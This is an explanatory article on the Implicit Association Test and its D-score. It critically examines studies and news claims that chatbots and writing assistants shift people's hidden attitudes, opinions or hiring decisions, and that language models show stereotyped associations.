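# How far to trust claims that AI systems change people's hidden attitudes

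## What a hidden attitude is and how the Implicit Association Test works

Researchers and journalists have claimed that chatbots, writing assistants and image generators change people's hidden attitudes. A hidden attitude, in this sense, is an evaluation or association that a person does not report, and may not know they have, but that researchers infer from an indirect test. The test is usually the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that three psychologists at the University of Washington published in 1998.

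In an experiment described in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,247 people in the United States who had just read ten short social-media exchanges. For some participants, half of the exchanges contained a stereotype about women and a reply, written by ChatGPT, that countered it. Everyone then took an IAT on gender, career and family. The replies made no significant difference to scores overall, though the researchers reported lower scores among older readers and higher ones among younger women. An IAT score is a ratio of response times, and whether it should be called an attitude depends on how the test produces it.

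### Asking people and timing them

An explicit measure is a direct question about what people think or feel. Kiritchenko and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with five statements, one of which was "Women are generally not as smart as men", on a scale from 0 to 100. Other researchers have people rate their warmth towards a group on a "thermometer" from 0 to 10, or say whether they prefer young people, prefer old people or like both equally.

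People can tell what such a question is about, and some give the answer that sounds acceptable instead of saying what they think. Psychologists call this social-desirability bias. Others may be unable to report an association because they have never noticed it.

Researchers can partly get around people's unwillingness to admit an attitude while still relying on questions. Kiritchenko and colleagues showed participants a list of harmless statements, such as preferring Indian food to Italian or liking blue, and asked only how many they agreed with. A random half saw one more statement, that men are better leaders than women. If people with the longer list agree with 2.3 statements on average and people with the shorter list agree with 2.1, then about a fifth of the group must agree that men are better leaders, and no individual has had to admit it. However, this method doesn't help when people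 are unaware of the association.

An indirect measure avoids both problems, at least in principle. Researchers infer an attitude from how a person performs a task, such as how fast they respond or how many errors they make, without asking about the attitude. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Lane, Banaji and colleagues, 2007) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist F. C. Donders, who noticed that people respond faster when the right hand answers a signal on the right than when it answers a signal on the left. Easier mental tasks take less time, so a difference in time between two tasks can indicate which one a person finds easier, regardless of what the person would say.

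Psychologists use the word "implicit" in two ways, which causes some confusion. Some apply it to mental processes that run automatically or outside awareness. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, prefer to apply it to the measure, so that "implicit" means only "indirectly measured". They argue that methodological work of the late 1980s and early 1990s had already shown that indirect measures do not capture only unconscious processes, nor direct questions only conscious ones. In this usage, implicit bias is a difference, shown by an indirect test, in how readily someone links social groups with traits or with good and bad. The person may be quite aware of it. Popular accounts tend to go further than this. Even *About the IAT*, a page by Project Implicit, the research project that hosts the test online, introduces it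 as a tool for thinking about "unconscious biases".

The same page distinguishes attitudes from stereotypes, which headlines rarely do. An attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad, while a stereotype is a belief that most members of a group share some characteristic. An IAT can address either, depending on the words used in it, and the test on gender and career addresses a stereotype.

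Lane and colleagues compared indirect scores with plain answers for 17 tests that visitors to two public websites had taken. The median correlation was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Correlations ranged from 0.13 for attitudes to age to 0.75 for the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election, and the correlation for gender and career was 0.16. People talk more freely about candidates than about social groups, so the pattern fits the idea that the test picks up something people leave out of their answers. But a low correlation also arises when one of the two measures is noisy, or when they measure different things altogether, and these figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

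### Where the test came from

Mahzarin Banaji and Anthony Greenwald sketched the method in a grant proposal of January 1994, part of which Lane and colleagues reprint. In the sketch, male and female words shared keys with pleasant and unpleasant ones. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998), the first publication of the method, opens with a thought experiment. Saying "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, is easy. If you instead say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names, you will slow down or make mistakes, because you already associate faces and names of the same gender. The size of the slowdown measures how strongly you associate them.

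In the first of their three experiments, 32 students sorted faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. In the second, Japanese Americans and Korean Americans each found it easier to pair their own group with pleasant words. In the third, White students who described themselves as unprejudiced sorted faster when White first names, rather than Black ones, shared a key with pleasant words. This last result made the test famous because it seemed to reveal a preference that people consciously rejected.

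The IAT spread quickly. Visitors to a demonstration website at Yale completed about 1.2 million tests between October 1998 and May 2002, and by 2021 researchers had used the IAT in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles.

### Seven blocks of sorting

The original procedure had five steps. The standard version now has seven blocks totaling 190 trials and takes five to ten minutes. The test on gender and career illustrates the procedure.

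A participant sees category labels in the upper left and upper right corners of a screen and one word at a time in the middle. The participant presses the E key if the word belongs to a category on the left and the I key if it belongs to one on the right. A red X appears after a wrong key, and in the usual version the participant must press the correct key before the next word appears. Kiritchenko and colleagues used seven women's names such as Anna, Emily and Rebecca, seven men's names such as Ben, Daniel and Paul, seven career words such as "office" and "salary", and seven family words such as "wedding" and "children".

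| Block | Usual trials | Left key (E) | Right key (I) | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Female | Male | No |
| 2 | 20 | Family | Career | No |
| 3 | 20 | Female or Family | Male or Career | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | Female or Family | Male or Career | Yes |
| 5 | 30 | Male | Female | No |
| 6 | 20 | Male or Family | Female or Career | Yes |
| 7 | 40 | Male or Family | Female or Career | Yes |

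Participants learn the keys in blocks 1 and 2. Block 3 combines the two tasks, with names alternating strictly with career or family words. The left key is correct for "Emily" and "wedding", and the right key is correct for "Paul" and "salary". Somebody who links women with family can treat the two categories on each key almost as one. Block 4 continues the same task. Block 5 uses only names and swaps their sides. Blocks 6 and 7 combine the tasks again with the names on their new sides, so "Emily" now shares a key with "salary". A participant with the stereotypical association now has to use different keys for categories they link, which takes time.

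Test takers never state an opinion. Project Implicit (2025) tells them that they don't have to agree with a pairing such as Female and Family; they only have to follow the sorting rule. Each word has one correct category throughout the test. "Anna" always belongs under Female and "corporation" under Career, and only the keys assigned to those categories change.

The pairing that comes first tends to have an advantage, because practice with one arrangement interferes with the next. To counter this, half of the participants start with the stereotypical pairing and half with its opposite, and block 5 has extra trials so that people can unlearn the old sides. Other influences cancel out without special measures. Right-handed people may be slower with the left hand, as Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out, but they should be slower with it under both pairings.

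### From response times to a D-score

The result of an IAT is the D-score: the difference in mean response time between the two pairings, divided by the person's own variability. It dates from 2003. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, tried out several ways of scoring on large sets of data from the Yale website, and the D-score did best overall. For a participant who starts with the stereotypical pairing, the steps are these:

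1. Discard blocks 1, 2 and 5.
2. Drop every trial slower than 10 seconds. Drop the whole participant if more than a tenth of the trials are faster than 300 milliseconds (ms), since such people are hitting keys without reading.
3. Penalise errors. If the program waits for the correct key, the clock simply runs on until the participant presses it. If it does not, replace the time of the wrong answer with the block's mean for correct answers plus 600 ms.
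4. Work out the mean time for each remaining block. Subtract block 3 from block 6, and block 4 from block 7.
5. Divide each difference by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of all the trials in its two blocks taken together.
6. Average the two results.

As a formula, with M for a block's mean time and SD for the standard deviation across a pair of blocks:

D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇]

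For participants who start with the opposite pairing, researchers reverse the subtraction, so that the sign means the same for everyone.

If a participant averages 700 ms in block 3 and 800 ms in block 6, with a pooled standard deviation of 250 ms, the 100 ms difference divided by 250 ms is 0.40. With practice, the same person becomes faster and more consistent, averaging 650 ms in block 4 and 722 ms in block 7, with a standard deviation of 180 ms. The 72 ms difference divided by 180 ms is also 0.40. The D-score is the average of these two results, 0.40.

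A "pooled" standard deviation usually leaves out the gap between groups, but here it is calculated from all the trials of both blocks together, so the gap between the blocks adds to it. If blocks 3 and 6 each had 40 trials and the same internal spread, that spread would be about 246 ms in the example, and dividing by it would give 0.41 instead of 0.40. Including the gap makes little difference at this size, but it limits how large the score can get. If a participant took exactly 700 ms on every trial of one block and exactly 800 ms on every trial of the other, the standard deviation would be 50 ms, all of it from the gap, and D would be 2. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* (Nosek, Bar-Anan and colleagues, 2014) gives the possible range as −2 to +2 for blocks of equal size.

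Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for slower people's tendency to produce bigger gaps. Someone who takes twice as long over everything, with means of 1,400 and 1,600 ms, has a gap of 200 ms, but their standard deviation also doubles, to 500 ms, so the score stays at 0.40. The correction works fairly well in real data, though not perfectly. Among strong supporters of George W. Bush or Al Gore in the 2003 analysis, the difference in means was about six times as large for the slowest twentieth of participants as for the fastest. With the D-score, the ratio fell to about 1.4.

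The other steps rest on similar findings. Errors are informative, because those supporters pressed the wrong key on 12.4 per cent of trials when their candidate shared a key with unpleasant words, but on only 5.5 per cent when he shared one with pleasant words. The shorter blocks, 3 and 6, were originally treated as practice, but their D-scores correlated 0.75 with what people said about the candidates, compared with 0.70 for the longer blocks and 0.77 for the average of both. Researchers therefore score the shorter and longer pairs of blocks separately and give them equal weight.

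A score of zero means that the participant was equally fast, by this measure, under both pairings. Greenwald and his co-authors interpret it as the absence of a preference or stereotype, although critics dispute that interpretation. The sign only shows which pairing was faster, and its direction depends on which pairing researchers subtract from the other. In the example, a positive score means faster sorting when women shared a key with family and men with career, and a negative score means the reverse. Another study could use the opposite direction, so readers need to check before treating a "lower" score as less biased. A score of 0.40 does not mean that someone is 40 per cent biased. Because each key serves two categories, the same score can come from a strong link between women and family, a strong link between men and career, or some of each.

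### D-scores and Cohen's d

Research papers also report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation across people. It resembles the D-score, and papers sometimes write both as "d". In the 2003 paper, Greenwald and colleagues chose the capital letter to mark both the similarity and the difference. The D-score describes one person and uses the variation among that person's trials, whereas Cohen's d describes a group or a comparison of groups.

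A mean D-score and Cohen's d can differ widely for the same data. Across 83,084 online tests on gender and career, Lane and colleagues give a mean D-score of 0.39 and a Cohen's d of 1.10. Because there is only one group, d here measures how many standard deviations the group's mean lies from zero. Dividing 0.39 by 1.10 therefore gives the standard deviation of individual D-scores, about 0.35. No fixed factor converts one measure to the other. In the same collection, the tests on race and good or bad, on gender and science, and on race and weapons all had a mean D-score of 0.37, but their values of Cohen's d were 0.86, 0.93 and 1.00 respectively.

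Confusing Cohen's d with the D-score matters a good deal for claims about AI. Suppose researchers report that a chatbot reduced implicit bias "by 0.2". If this is Cohen's d, and scores vary as they did online, the mean D-score fell by only 0.07, for example from 0.39 to 0.32. If it is a change in the D-score itself, the mean fell from 0.39 to 0.19, a drop of about half, and Cohen's d would be nearly 0.6. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

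### Single people and groups

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error, and researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. In a test that measures response times in milliseconds, even a sneeze can add error. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour or other outcomes outside the test. A reliable test can still lack predictive validity for a given outcome, just as a bathroom scale gives consistent readings that don't predict a person's honesty.

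Kiritchenko and colleagues assigned participants at random to four groups. One read only neutral exchanges, one read stereotypes with non-committal replies, and two read stereotypes with different kinds of counter-argument. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in the associations people already had. If the mean scores then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what people read, even though nobody took the test beforehand.

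This logic applies to averages over many people, not to a single score. Project Implicit's *Ethical Considerations* state that the IAT "cannot and should not be used for diagnostic or selection purposes". These guidelines allow the test to be used for teaching jurors about implicit bias, but not for choosing them. Project Implicit compares a score to a blood pressure reading, which changes with stress, tiredness and coffee. In the 2021 recommendations, Greenwald and colleagues likewise consider the test good enough to compare the means of experimental groups, but not to describe a person who has taken it once. Researchers can therefore properly use the IAT to compare hundreds of chatbot users with hundreds of other people, but a website can't properly use one user's score after a conversation to tell them how the chatbot changed their hidden attitudes.

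## Finding out what is being claimed

Comparing hundreds of chatbot users with hundreds of other people can reveal hidden attitudes only if researchers measured those attitudes. In several of the studies behind recent headlines, they instead asked people for their opinions, watched them make choices, or tested only the AI. Journalists, and sometimes the researchers, used words such as "hidden", "covert" and "subconscious" for all these results. Readers therefore need to find out what was hidden, from whom, and what the researchers measured.

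Suppose that managers at an engineering firm use a chatbot to help with recruitment, and a newspaper reports that it has "secretly made them more sexist". The report could mean any of the following:

- The managers now take longer to sort words when women's names share a key with engineering terms. Their associations on an indirect test have changed.
- The managers now say that men make better engineers, and don't realise that the chatbot influenced them. Their stated opinions have changed without their noticing.
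- The managers now shortlist fewer women. Their decisions have changed.
- The chatbot's drafts favour men in a way that the managers can't easily see. The AI's slant is hidden, whether or not it affects anyone.
- The chatbot links men's names with engineering when researchers give it a list of names and jobs. The model shows associations like those in an IAT, and nobody has tested the managers.

Only the changed sorting times would show a change in hidden attitudes. Kiritchenko and colleagues tested such a claim by giving people an IAT after showing them ChatGPT's replies to stereotypes. Each of the other four claims can be true even if that one is false. For example, a manager who accepts the chatbot's shortlist because it is late on a Friday has made a different decision, but perhaps nothing else about them has changed.

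### Opinions that changed without people noticing

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, wrote that biased suggestions can "covertly shift a person's underlying attitudes". Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* says in its headline that autocomplete "changes how you think". Both articles describe Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

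In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others used autocomplete from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had set up to favour testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, without autocomplete. Afterwards everyone answered a survey about standardised testing and several unrelated topics, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess. On a five-point scale, people who had used autocomplete were on average nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. The average would shift by that much if about half of them moved a full point and the rest did not move.

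The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4, a more advanced model. This time the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task and again afterwards. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while those of the control group did not change.

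This is good evidence that biased autocomplete changes opinions, at least for a short time. But the survey was an explicit measure, in which participants stated their attitudes openly. The attitudes themselves were not hidden, though participants may not have known where they came from.

Most participants told the researchers that the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. The questions closely resemble those in an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions arguing for one side from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those given favourable suggestions said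 that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The shift in opinion had a Cohen's d of 0.22 for favourable suggestions and 0.19 for critical ones.

Participants who had used the assistant then rated their agreement with the statements "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument". Only 10 per cent noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their own views, compared with 30 per cent when they contradicted them. About a third of the people whose views matched the suggestions, and a fifth of those whose views did not, agreed that the assistant had affected their thinking or argument.

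Neither statement is a clean measure of awareness. People tend to find arguments reasonable when they agree with them, as someone just persuaded by the suggestions will. Calling the suggestions balanced may therefore be a result of the influence, and is weak evidence of whether the person noticed it. The other statement covers more than a change of opinion, so a participant who borrowed an argument but kept the same opinion could truthfully agree with it. A participant whose opinion moved slightly can't know what they would have said without the assistant. Even the researchers could detect the shift only by comparing groups.

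A more telling result, reported among the technical details, is that the assistant also affected what people remembered believing before the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues asked about this at the end of the study, as a rough substitute for asking beforehand, and found an effect of 14 per cent of a standard deviation. If people remember their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was, they can honestly report that little has changed.

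Jakesch and colleagues went further and suggested that the influence was "at least partly subconscious". Besides the answers about awareness, they cited the way posts leaned towards the AI's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. But the posts included text that participants had accepted from the assistant, so the early lean may just reflect that text and doesn't show when the writers' own opinions changed.

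Failing to notice an influence is also different from being influenced by an unconscious process. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the newer experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism, and listed several possible ones. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily. They may also have "consciously adjusted their self-reported attitude" to match their essays. Dolan's statement that the influence "often bypasses our conscious awareness" goes beyond the evidence, because one of the leading explanations is a conscious process.

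Autocomplete shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did, so the information in the suggestions can't account for the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted no suggested words. Some of them may have put the AI's points into their own words, which would reconcile the two results, though the count of accepted suggestions doesn't show whether they did.

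In the second experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand that the autocomplete suggestions were biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. "Covert" is therefore a doubtful description of how the suggestions work, because the slant was no longer hidden from people who had been told beforehand. Some of them may have ignored or disbelieved the warning, but the result gives no sign that the bias must be hidden to affect opinions.

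News reports can misdescribe the task, so their descriptions are also worth checking. Participants wrote essays with the assistant and gave their opinions in a survey afterwards. Scientific American wrote that they filled in a survey and that some received autocomplete suggestions for their answers. If that were right, the AI would have helped write the answers that the researchers used to measure opinions, and the result would be much less convincing.

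### Decisions that followed the AI's advice

People can act on biased advice without adopting the opinion behind it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this happens in an imaginary hiring task. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. Their names and membership of student or cultural groups signalled their race. The fifth candidate lacked the right qualifications, so anyone paying attention had to choose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates.

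Participants saw no advice in the first round. In the other three, a green tick or red cross showed whether an AI supposedly recommended each candidate, though the researchers had fixed these recommendations in advance. Neutral advice favoured one candidate from each group. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models did when the researchers had them rank similar résumés, or favoured the other group to the same degree. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. The researchers excluded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate and others affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 528 people and 1,526 rounds in the analysis.

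| Advice shown | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group recommended | 9% | 14% |

The widely repeated 90 per cent figure comes from cases where the AI's advice was severely biased and the job was high-status, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst. When the bias was moderate, which is closer to how real models behaved, people followed the advice almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates about 74 per cent of the time on average, and participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time.

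These results show clearly that decisions changed, but not that anybody's attitude to race did, and one comparison suggests that attitudes mostly stayed the same. Some participants judged candidates for low-status jobs and saw moderate advice favouring White candidates in one round and severe advice excluding them in another. They chose a White majority 70 per cent of the time with the moderate advice and 14 per cent with the severe advice. Attitudes are unlikely to swing so far within a few minutes. A simpler explanation is that people used the ticks to choose between equally good candidates because doing so had no downside for them.

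People's own accounts of their decisions were not very reliable either. Participants who said the AI's recommendations had not been important still changed their choices by 49 percentage points, on average, when severe advice went against the usual stereotype, compared with 4 points when it matched the stereotype. So researchers can detect influence that people don't report by studying their decisions, without measuring hidden attitudes.

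Wilson and colleagues' study is easy to misread because it used an IAT. The test measured associations between race and social status, and each participant took it once, either before or after the hiring task. The researchers checked whether the scores helped predict participants' choices, and found that they did not significantly improve the predictions. They did not analyse whether the AI's advice had changed the scores.

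They also labelled the scores Cohen's d and applied that measure's thresholds for small, medium and large effects, but the scores were D-scores. The average D-score on the test comparing White and Black people was 0.26, which would be small if it were Cohen's d. The standard deviation between people was 0.465, so Cohen's d for the group was about 0.56, a medium effect.

The IAT also served as a preliminary task. The University of Washington wrote in its press release that "bias dropped 13%" when participants began with the test. The study does not show that the IAT reduced implicit bias, or that it made people 13 per cent less likely to follow biased advice, though a reader could easily take the press release to mean either. In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the chance of choosing candidates who go against common stereotypes "can increase by 13%".

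The researchers randomly assigned the order of the two tasks, so comparing the two orders is a fair experiment. People who did the hiring task first favoured White candidates somewhat more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among people who took the IAT first, this gap shrank or reversed. The overall interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the comparisons between individual pairs of conditions was. The 13 per cent figure, which refers to Black candidates for high-status jobs, therefore describes a trend that was not statistically significant on its own. The figure for Hispanic candidates was similar. For Asian candidates, the trend came from a 12.6 per cent fall in how often people preferred them for low-status jobs. All these figures appear to be percentage-point differences between predicted probabilities, not proportional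 reductions in total bias.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that taking an IAT can make people more resilient to biased AI recommendations. But the significant interaction they found did not involve the recommendations. It came from an analysis that combined rounds with biased advice, neutral advice and no advice, and they report no significant evidence that task order changed how closely people followed the AI.

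The trend may also have a more ordinary explanation. People who took the IAT first had just spent about five minutes sorting racial groups with words about status. Some may have guessed that the hiring task was about race and chosen accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants who started with the hiring task did no comparable exercise beforehand, so the study can't separate any effect specific to the IAT from the effect of being reminded about race. Wilson and colleagues note that other ways of making people think about stereotypes might work as well.

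### A hidden slant in the AI's text

In other reports, "hidden" describes the AI's output. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) announced an experiment on summaries of historical events, and Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) also referred to chatbots' "hidden biases". The study itself, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), uses "latent" bias to mean a slant that appears in a model's text even when nobody has asked for one.

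In this preregistered experiment, 1,912 people read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All versions were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

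The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries, 3.57 after the default AI summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The difference between the default AI summaries and Wikipedia's is a Cohen's d of 0.14. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the default AI summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia's about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

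The study addresses two claims. The first is that GPT-4o's text has a slant. Shu and colleagues supported this by examining its summaries of many similar events, which also tended towards a liberal framing. The second is that the slant affects readers' opinions, and the evidence for this is weaker. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect within these groups.

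Every participant read either the AI's version or Wikipedia's, so the experiment shows only that opinions differed between the two groups. It can't show whether the AI's version moved people in a liberal direction, Wikipedia's moved them in a conservative one, or both. A group that read nothing would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

This experiment also measured people's stated opinions. Even if every reader missed the slant, the results would be evidence that a subtle text influenced open opinions, not hidden attitudes. Karell, the senior author, called the effects "modest" in Yale University's announcement and added that they could compound if people often used chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment can't test it, because people read only two summaries.

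### Associations in the models themselves

Some studies of "implicit bias in AI" involve no human participants. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3. These models largely avoid stereotypes when asked about them directly. On one standard benchmark of ambiguous questions, GPT-4 correctly answered that it had too little information 98 per cent of the time.

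The researchers therefore adapted the idea of the IAT. They gave a model two names and a mixed list of words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. With Julia and Ben as the names, and with words about weddings and offices, the score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

If a model assigns five wedding words and two office words to Julia, and two wedding words and five office words to Ben, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. An even split gives 0, and a completely stereotypical split gives 1. In one example, GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

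Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes with more than 33,000 prompts, and the models showed stereotypical patterns for 19 of them. The researchers also had the models make small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. For GPT-4, each one-unit increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The researchers acknowledge that the association and decision tasks closely resembled each other, so a link between them is weaker evidence about decisions in ordinary use.

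This test doesn't measure response times, and its score is unrelated to the D-score, though the two look similar. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly. They add that indirect measurement doesn't establish whether anything is conscious or unconscious in a model or a person.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) looked for something closer to response time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Lee and Lai measured the length of these steps in tokens, which are short pieces of text. In one test, they told five models to assign men's names to "career" and women's names to "family", or to do the opposite, and then gave them one name at a time. They ran ten tests of this type, on subjects ranging from flowers and insects to race. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens, on average, when the instructions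 went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same tendency in most of the tests.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on the race and gender tests, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Its written reasoning mentioned the IAT by name in about 16 per cent of cases, so it had often identified the test. The comparison with people is strained here because the human IAT requires quick answers to limit deliberation, whereas reasoning tokens are a written form of deliberation. Lee and Lai note that their models faced no time pressure and could use as many tokens as they needed.

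Similar terms make these studies easy to confuse with research on people. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and reported a "mean IAT bias" of 0.61 for race. Here, IAT stands for "Implicit Association Task", which they gave to the models, so 0.61 is not a D-score and does not measure bias in people. They also found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias, although *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that it does in some cases.

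A model's associations could affect people only through output that people see. The experiment on hiring advice is evidence for part of this process, because Wilson and colleagues based the moderate advice on rankings by real models and participants then followed it. Researchers would also have to measure users' associations before claiming that a model passes its own associations on to them.

### Matching the measure to the claim

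| Claim | Measure that would support it | Measure often offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI changed people's implicit associations | An indirect test, such as an IAT, that randomly assigned groups take after using the AI | An opinion survey, or a model's score on an IAT-style task |
| AI changed people's opinions without their noticing | A direct question that shows a shift from a control group, plus a separate measure of whether people recognised the influence | A rating of whether the AI's text was balanced |
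| AI changed people's decisions | The choices people make with and without the AI's advice | People's own account of how important the advice was |
| The AI's slant was hidden | An analysis of the AI's text, plus a check on whether readers detect the slant | A shift in readers' opinions |
| The model shows IAT-like associations | Its word pairings, or the length of its reasoning, across many prompts | Its answers to direct questions about stereotypes |

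## What an IAT score reflects besides associations

When randomly assigned groups have different IAT scores after using an AI tool, the tool probably changed something about how they respond, but not necessarily their associations. A D-score is calculated from how long people take to press keys, so anything that slows them more under one pairing than the other will raise or lower it.

### What makes up a response time

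Suppose a participant sees the name "Emily" and must press a key that stands for both Female and Career. The participant spends some of the response time seeing the word and moving a finger, which psychologists call non-decision time. The rest is spent deciding, and its length depends on how easily the participant works out the correct key (decision ease) and how certain they need to be before pressing it (response caution). The traditional interpretation of the D-score assumes that the two pairings differ mainly in decision ease.

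Psychologists can estimate the three components separately by modelling a decision as the gradual gathering of evidence. In a racing diffusion model, each key has a running total of evidence, which starts at zero when the word appears. Both totals rise unevenly because of random noise, though the correct key's total usually rises faster. The participant presses whichever key's total reaches a fixed threshold first. Decision ease is the speed at which evidence for the correct key builds up, and response caution is the height of the threshold. Leaving aside the competition between the keys, the average is:

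response time = non-decision time + (evidence needed ÷ evidence gathered per second)

A slow average response time could therefore come from a high threshold or from slow gathering of evidence. Errors help to distinguish the two. When evidence for the correct key builds up slowly, people take longer and press the wrong key more often. A higher threshold also slows people down, but it makes them more accurate because random noise has more time to even out. Researchers estimate the threshold and the rate at which evidence builds up by finding the values that best reproduce a person's errors and the whole spread of their response times.

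### Caution in 115,601 people's results

LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, applied a racing diffusion model to existing IAT data from 115,601 people on 39 topics, from age and race to economic policy. They found that response caution explained a significant amount of the variation in D-scores beyond what decision ease explained. In the first preprint version, they reported that this was still true after accounting for non-decision time. Caution was also the best predictor of the biases people openly reported.

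In *New study challenges the core assumption*, Dolan (2026) gives the sample as 109,000 sessions and describes caution as a person's "conscious effort to avoid making mistakes". The model estimates how much evidence people gathered before responding. People may require more evidence without deciding to, so the model does not establish that the effort is conscious.

The main problem is caution that differs between the two pairings. *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, an article from Chicago Booth, where LaFollette works, reports that people tend to be especially cautious under the pairing that goes against the usual association, which inflates their D-scores. They can do this because they know which pairing is in force before each word appears. An earlier conference poster by two of the researchers, *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing* (LaFollette and Rubez, 2023),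 found that caution distorted scores more on socially sensitive tests, which suggests that the problem is worse on the topics that interest people most.

The researchers told Chicago Booth that they consider the IAT crude and want a better test, but that their study does not invalidate it. Older data support that last claim. In the 2003 analysis of Bush and Gore supporters, people made more than twice as many errors when their candidate shared a key with unpleasant words. Extra caution alone would have made them more accurate, so the pairing must also have been harder for them.

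An association may also cause caution, because someone who notices that a pairing is difficult may slow down to avoid mistakes. This would help explain why caution is related to openly reported bias. However, someone without the association might slow down just as much for fear of looking prejudiced, and would get the same D-score.

These estimates depend on the model. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) stresses that valid conclusions require a close match between the task and the model's assumptions. The IAT is not an ideal match because most people make few errors on it, which leaves less information for separating how cautiously they respond from how easily they sort the items.

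### The same score by different routes

Maya and Tom are invented test takers who both need 300 ms to see a word and press a key. The units of evidence are arbitrary.

| Person and pairing | Evidence needed | Evidence gathered per second | Decision time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, stereotypical | 100 | 250 | 400 ms | 700 ms |
| Maya, opposite | 100 | 200 | 500 ms | 800 ms |
| Tom, stereotypical | 100 | 250 | 400 ms | 700 ms |
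| Tom, opposite | 125 | 250 | 500 ms | 800 ms |

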